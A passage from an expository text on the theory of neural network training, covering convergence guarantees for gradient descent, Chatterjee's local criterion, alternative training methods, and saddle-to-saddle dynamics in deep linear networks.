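*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* covers finite networks, including multi-layer transformers, and does not require the weights to stay near their starting values. It assumes the squared loss, inputs with a continuous distribution, and layers made of analytic functions, which have a convergent power series around every point. The last condition excludes ReLU but allows smooth activations such as GELU, which is common in transformers.

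Only one layer near the output has to be wide. With N examples and d outputs, more than Nd neurons in that layer are enough. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so this means more than 500,000 neurons, nearly a thousand times the width of the fully connected networks in the random-label experiments.

From almost every starting point, gradient descent with suitable step sizes reaches a region where the gradient is smaller than a chosen tolerance. At step s, the bound on the loss is multiplied by 1 − cμₛ, where μₛ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel and c depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The theorem guarantees that μₛ is positive at every step, but not that it stays above a fixed positive level.

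A positive μₛ alone does not ensure that the loss reaches zero. Suppose the successive factors are 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on. Each reduces the bound, but their product never falls below ½, so the theorem would guarantee only that the loss halves. The paper describes the result as convergence to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, not a global minimum.

The learning rate must be small enough for the loss to fall at every step, so the theorem does not cover training at the edge of stability. Unlike in many kernel theorems, the permitted rate need not shrink as the largest layer widens. But a smaller tolerance can require smaller steps, because the proof may then have to bound the curvature over a larger region.

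The theorem allows the features to change but doesn't show that they do. The positive eigenvalue comes from the one wide layer and would still be positive if all the earlier layers kept their initial random weights. The theorem therefore extends the full-rank argument from the landscape to the path of gradient descent, but doesn't identify any benefit from feature learning.

### Chatterjee's local criterion

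Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, proves convergence to zero loss at a fixed width but places strong restrictions on the data and the starting weights. The theorem, which first appeared in 2022, uses a criterion that involves only a ball around the start. Let α be the smallest value of ‖∇F‖²/F in a ball of radius r. If the initial loss satisfies

4F(0) < r²α,

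gradient flow stays in the ball and converges exponentially to a point with zero loss. Gradient descent does the same if its steps are small enough. This matches the distance bound for the PL* condition, with α = 2μ.

Chatterjee applies the criterion to networks with smooth, strictly increasing activations that are zero at zero. At initialization, the first layer's weights and all the biases are zero, the weights between hidden layers are positive, and the output weights are large. The positive weights prevent contributions to the gradient from cancelling.

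The two-weight loss F = (vw − 1)² shows why large output weights help. If training starts with input weight w = 0 and output weight v = A, the ratio ‖∇F‖²/F = 4(v² + w²) is at least 4(A − r)² in a ball of radius r < A around the starting point. The criterion then becomes r(A − r) > 1, which r = A/2 satisfies whenever A > 2.

But a large A also makes training lazy, because it increases the scale of the output. By the time the two-weight network reaches zero loss, its tangent kernel has grown by 2.4 per cent if A is 3, but only 0.02 per cent if A is 10. So the features do not necessarily change in a network of fixed width, and Chatterjee's starting weights may even make change less likely.

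The theorem also requires the training inputs to be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input coordinates. A linear function could already fit any data that meet this condition. The random-label experiments had about 21 times as many examples as coordinates, and Chatterjee does not claim to explain ordinary training on datasets with many more examples than coordinates. The theorem still connects landscape and path in a simple way, because a condition on the shape of the loss in one ball determines where training from the ball's centre will end.

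### Guarantees for other training methods

Some proofs cover deep non-linear networks but replace gradient descent with a method that is easier to analyse. Akiyama (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*, introduces a separate variable V_{j,i} for the output of layer j on example i. The objective becomes

Σᵢ [‖W_L V_{L−1,i} − yᵢ‖² + γ Σⱼ ‖σ(WⱼV_{j−1,i}) − V_{j,i}‖²],

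where V_{0,i} is the input xᵢ and γ is a positive constant. The objective is zero only if each layer produces the outputs recorded in these variables and the last layer fits the targets.

The method updates one layer at a time, starting at the output. A strictly increasing activation has an inverse, so the method can compute the inputs a layer needs to produce the desired outputs. This passes the remaining error back to the first layer, which can remove it if the training inputs are linearly independent, as Akiyama and Chatterjee both assume. The loss can become arbitrarily small for a network of any depth. The ReLU has no inverse, so it requires a modified method with skip connections.

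Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, split training into stages, each of which minimises the loss plus a penalty on how far the network's function moves from its previous position. They use a Gauss–Newton flow, which rescales the gradient so that the function moves as directly as the network allows. The convergence rate then does not depend on the tangent kernel's eigenvalues, even at a fixed finite width.

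Their proof assumes that each stage has a solution close to the current weights and that every small change to the weights changes the function. Even the two-weight network violates the second condition, because moving along the curve vw = 1 leaves its function unchanged. They also assume that the network can closely approximate the ideal result of each stage, which is part of what a theory of training would have to explain.

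Both theorems describe paths that ordinary gradient descent does not follow. Gradient descent has no separate variables for the layers' outputs, and the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel still determine its speed. The theorems show that other methods can train such networks, but do not explain why gradient descent succeeds.

### From saddle to saddle

Training from very small weights is the opposite of lazy training, and in a deep linear network one can calculate its course exactly. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the case of two weight layers in 2013. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the loss is, up to a constant,

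½‖W₂W₁ − M‖²,

where M is the target matrix. Suppose the two layers start out aligned with the singular directions of M and equally strong. Let a be the strength of the product W₂W₁ along one of these directions, and s the corresponding singular value of M. Under gradient flow,

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Each component grows slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off at s. It reaches half its final strength at time log(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), where a₀ is its initial strength.

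If M has singular values 3 and 1 and both components start at 10⁻⁶, they reach half strength at about t = 2.5 and t = 6.9, respectively. The network starts near the saddle where all the weights are zero, with a loss near 5. The loss drops to about 0.5 as the network learns the first component, then stays there for a while because the network is near another saddle, where it computes the best linear map of rank one. The network leaves that saddle by learning the second component, and the loss falls to zero.

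The layers don't need to be aligned at the start. While the weights are small, their component along a direction with singular value s grows like e^(st), so the direction with the largest s soon dominates. Smaller initial weights make the plateaus longer but hardly affect how long each drop takes.

For outputs along the first direction, the tangent kernel is 2a, which grows by a factor of three million, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.

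With L layers, the equation becomes

da/dt = L·a^(2 − 2/L)(s − a).

With three layers and the same initial strengths, the two components reach half strength at about t = 33 and t = 99. Both take longer because the saddle at zero is now degenerate.

This explanation uses both the shape of the landscape and the path of training. The landscape determines where the saddles are and the loss at each, and the path determines which saddles training approaches and how long it stays near them. In 2021, Jacot and co-workers conjectured that deep linear networks with small random initial weights pass through a sequence of saddles of increasing rank during training. They proved this only for the passage between the first two.

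Non-linear networks can show similar plateaus. Mei and colleagues trained 800 ReLU neurons on a task that depended on 60 of 320 input dimensions. The loss became very small only after long flat stretches, which the mean-field equation reproduced. They did not identify a saddle for each stretch, so the resemblance to the linear case is only suggestive. A non-linear network can also fail to complete such a sequence of plateaus if it ends at a bad minimum, as in the teacher–student experiments, or reaches a saddle as flat as the one for parity.

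Small initial weights are not always necessary for fitting the data. In a two-dimensional experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained ReLU student networks on outputs from a teacher network with three neurons. The student's neurons lined up with the teacher's when the initial weights were small, but barely moved when the initial weights were large. The training loss was close to zero in both cases.
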